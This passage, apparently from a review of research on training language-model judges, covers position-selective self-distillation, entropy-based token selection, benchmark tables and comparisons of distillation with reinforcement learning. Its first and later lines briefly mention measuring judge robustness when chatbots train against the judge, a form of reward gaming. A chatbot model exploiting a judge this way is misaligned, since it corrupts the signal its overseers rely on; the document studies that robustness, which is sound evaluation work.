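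These results cover agreement with one model and robustness when a chatbot trains against the judge. Longer traces helped, which fits the idea that the judge uses what it writes, but the team didn't test filler text to check whether the extra tokens alone could explain the benefit.

### Feedback on the choice of criteria

A judge that chooses the wrong criterion can reach the wrong verdict even if it applies that criterion carefully. For the Tips slogans, a judge that starts with "creativity" may well pick B, while one that starts with "following the request" should pick A. A reward based only on the verdict gives the choice of criterion the same credit as every other token. Hong, Yu and colleagues tried to train that choice more directly in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026).

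In their method, the student writes a critique of two answers. The same model then rereads the critique with one addition, a sentence or two in which a person explains which answer is better and why. This better-informed copy acts as the teacher. It doesn't write a new critique, but at each token it gives its own probabilities for what should come next, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them:

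loss = (1/T) × Σ_t KL( P(· | s_t) ‖ P(· | s_t, z) )

Here T is the number of tokens, s_t consists of the question, the answers and the critique up to token t, and z is the person's explanation. KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical.

The method trains the judge on the judge's own text, as in reinforcement learning, with a target at every token, as in distillation. The teacher has more information than the judge but isn't a stronger model.

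In 102 critiques, tokens that named or defined criteria made up 16.7% of the text but accounted for 44.4% of the loss. The person's explanation therefore disproportionately affected the teacher where the student was choosing its criteria.

Hong and colleagues then discarded most of the tokens. They used entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about its next token, and calculated the change that the explanation caused:

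ΔH = H(student) − H(teacher)

Suppose the student is about to name its first criterion and gives "creativity" 80% and "tone" 20%, an entropy of 0.50 nats. After reading that slogan B leaves out the product's name, the teacher gives 25% each to "relevance", "accuracy", "completeness" and "adherence", an entropy of 1.39 nats. ΔH, the student's entropy minus the teacher's, is then −0.89. If the teacher had instead put nearly all its probability on "relevance", ΔH would have been positive. The team dropped the 70% of tokens with the highest ΔH in each critique and trained on the rest, on the theory that high-ΔH tokens encourage the student to memorize one particular word.

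They compared this with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, with a reward based only on the verdict. Both methods used the same Qwen3 base models and pairs from HelpSteer3. The table gives accuracy for the 30-billion-parameter judges, and the last row gives an average for the smaller ones.

| Test | Verdict-only reward | Self-distillation, all tokens | Self-distillation, selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
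| Chat (RM-Bench) | 74.1% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| Factual accuracy (RewardBench 2) | 71.8% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Staying on topic (RewardBench 2) | 80.0% | 86.3% | 85.7% |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 95.6% | 94.5% | 95.6% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 87.4% | 81.4% | 84.2% |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 92.4% | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Average of both benchmarks | 80.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Average of both benchmarks, 4B judges | 76.1% | 77.7% | 79.0% |

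Self-distillation did better where judges have to decide what matters, and the verdict-only reward did about as well or better where the criterion is clear. Some of the differences are small. In mathematics, the gap between 87.4% and 84.2% is six problems out of 183. The choice of tokens also mattered. The average fell to 79.2% when the team kept the tokens with the highest ΔH instead, and it was 79.6% with a random selection. These results support the team's choice of tokens, but not necessarily its theory about memorization.

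The verdict-only judge was trained without the human explanations, so it also had less information to learn from. The combined reward that Wang and colleagues used on HelpSteer3 would have been a closer comparison, because it uses human reasons as well as verdicts.

This experiment measures accuracy. Its teacher has the same weakness that Kang and colleagues found in the legal experiment, where the teacher was given the outcome in advance. The student learns which criteria to name from a copy of itself that was given the reason one answer won, so the student could name the right criteria and still choose an answer for its style.

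The explanation often reveals the winner, so the teacher may be more certain than the student at the verdict token, and the selection will then tend to drop that token. If the judge becomes more accurate without direct training on its verdicts, the improvement may come from the criteria it now writes. But training on the criteria also changes the weights that produce the verdict, so only an intervention on the finished judge could show whether the criteria caused the improvement.

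### Judging the answers of newer models

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how accurately judges evaluate answers from models newer than those in their training data. They trained three base models on a teacher's explanations with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or both. On mathematics, all nine judges trained on older models' answers were less accurate on newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points, and no training method had the smallest drop for every base model. Retraining on newer answers raised accuracy by 0.3 to 2.0 points with supervised fine-tuning and by 4.3 to 7.0 with DPO. The study used no online reinforcement learning, so its results don't show how accuracy changes on newer models' answers for judges such as J1.

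### What else differs between the judges

The comparisons have conflicting results on which method gives better verdicts. Reinforcement learning beat imitation in *JudgeLRM*, but adding imitation helped in the Meta and Yale experiment. Several differences other than the training method could explain the conflict.

| Comparison | What the judge copied | Source of the labels | What the team measured |
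|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4's scores and short explanations | GPT-4 | Accuracy, and robustness to order for the RL-trained judge |
| Xu and colleagues | Gemini's traces with code, or its own | People and automatic checks | Accuracy |
| Liu and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b's long traces | gpt-oss-120b | Agreement, and robustness when chatbots train against the judge |
| Hong and colleagues | Its own probabilities after reading a person's explanation | People | Accuracy |
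| Singh and colleagues | A teacher's explanations | Known correct answers | Accuracy on newer answers and unfamiliar questions |

The length of the judges' reasoning is probably the most important difference between these experiments. The fine-tuned judges in *JudgeLRM* learned from short explanations, while the distilled judges at Meta and Yale learned to write nearly 1,000 tokens before giving a score. A comparison between a judge distilled from short explanations and an RL-trained judge that reasons at length will favour reinforcement learning, even if a distilled judge with equally long reasoning would do just as well.

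The teacher models differ in ability and in what they wrote. GPT-4 gave a score and then explained it, whereas gpt-oss-120b reasoned in writing before giving a score. Gemini could run code, and the team discarded its mistakes. These differences affect a distilled judge's results, so a poor result may reflect a poor choice of teacher or text more than a limit of learning by imitation.

Each team used the same base models for its own main comparison, but the base models differ between experiments, which affects what "reinforcement learning only" means. The Qwen3 judges at Meta and Yale started from models that could already write reasoning traces, so even the RL-only judges didn't have to learn this from the reward. JudgeLRM started from ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models.

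Evaluating judges on the teacher's labels favors the distilled judge. If GPT-4 or gpt-oss-120b makes a systematic mistake, a student that copies the mistake scores higher than one that avoids it. Reinforcement learning also pushes judges towards the mistake, because the reward comes from the same labels, but these judges don't copy the teacher's reasons for it. JudgeLRM's lead over the fine-tuned judges was wider on human labels than on GPT-4's, which is consistent with this bias.
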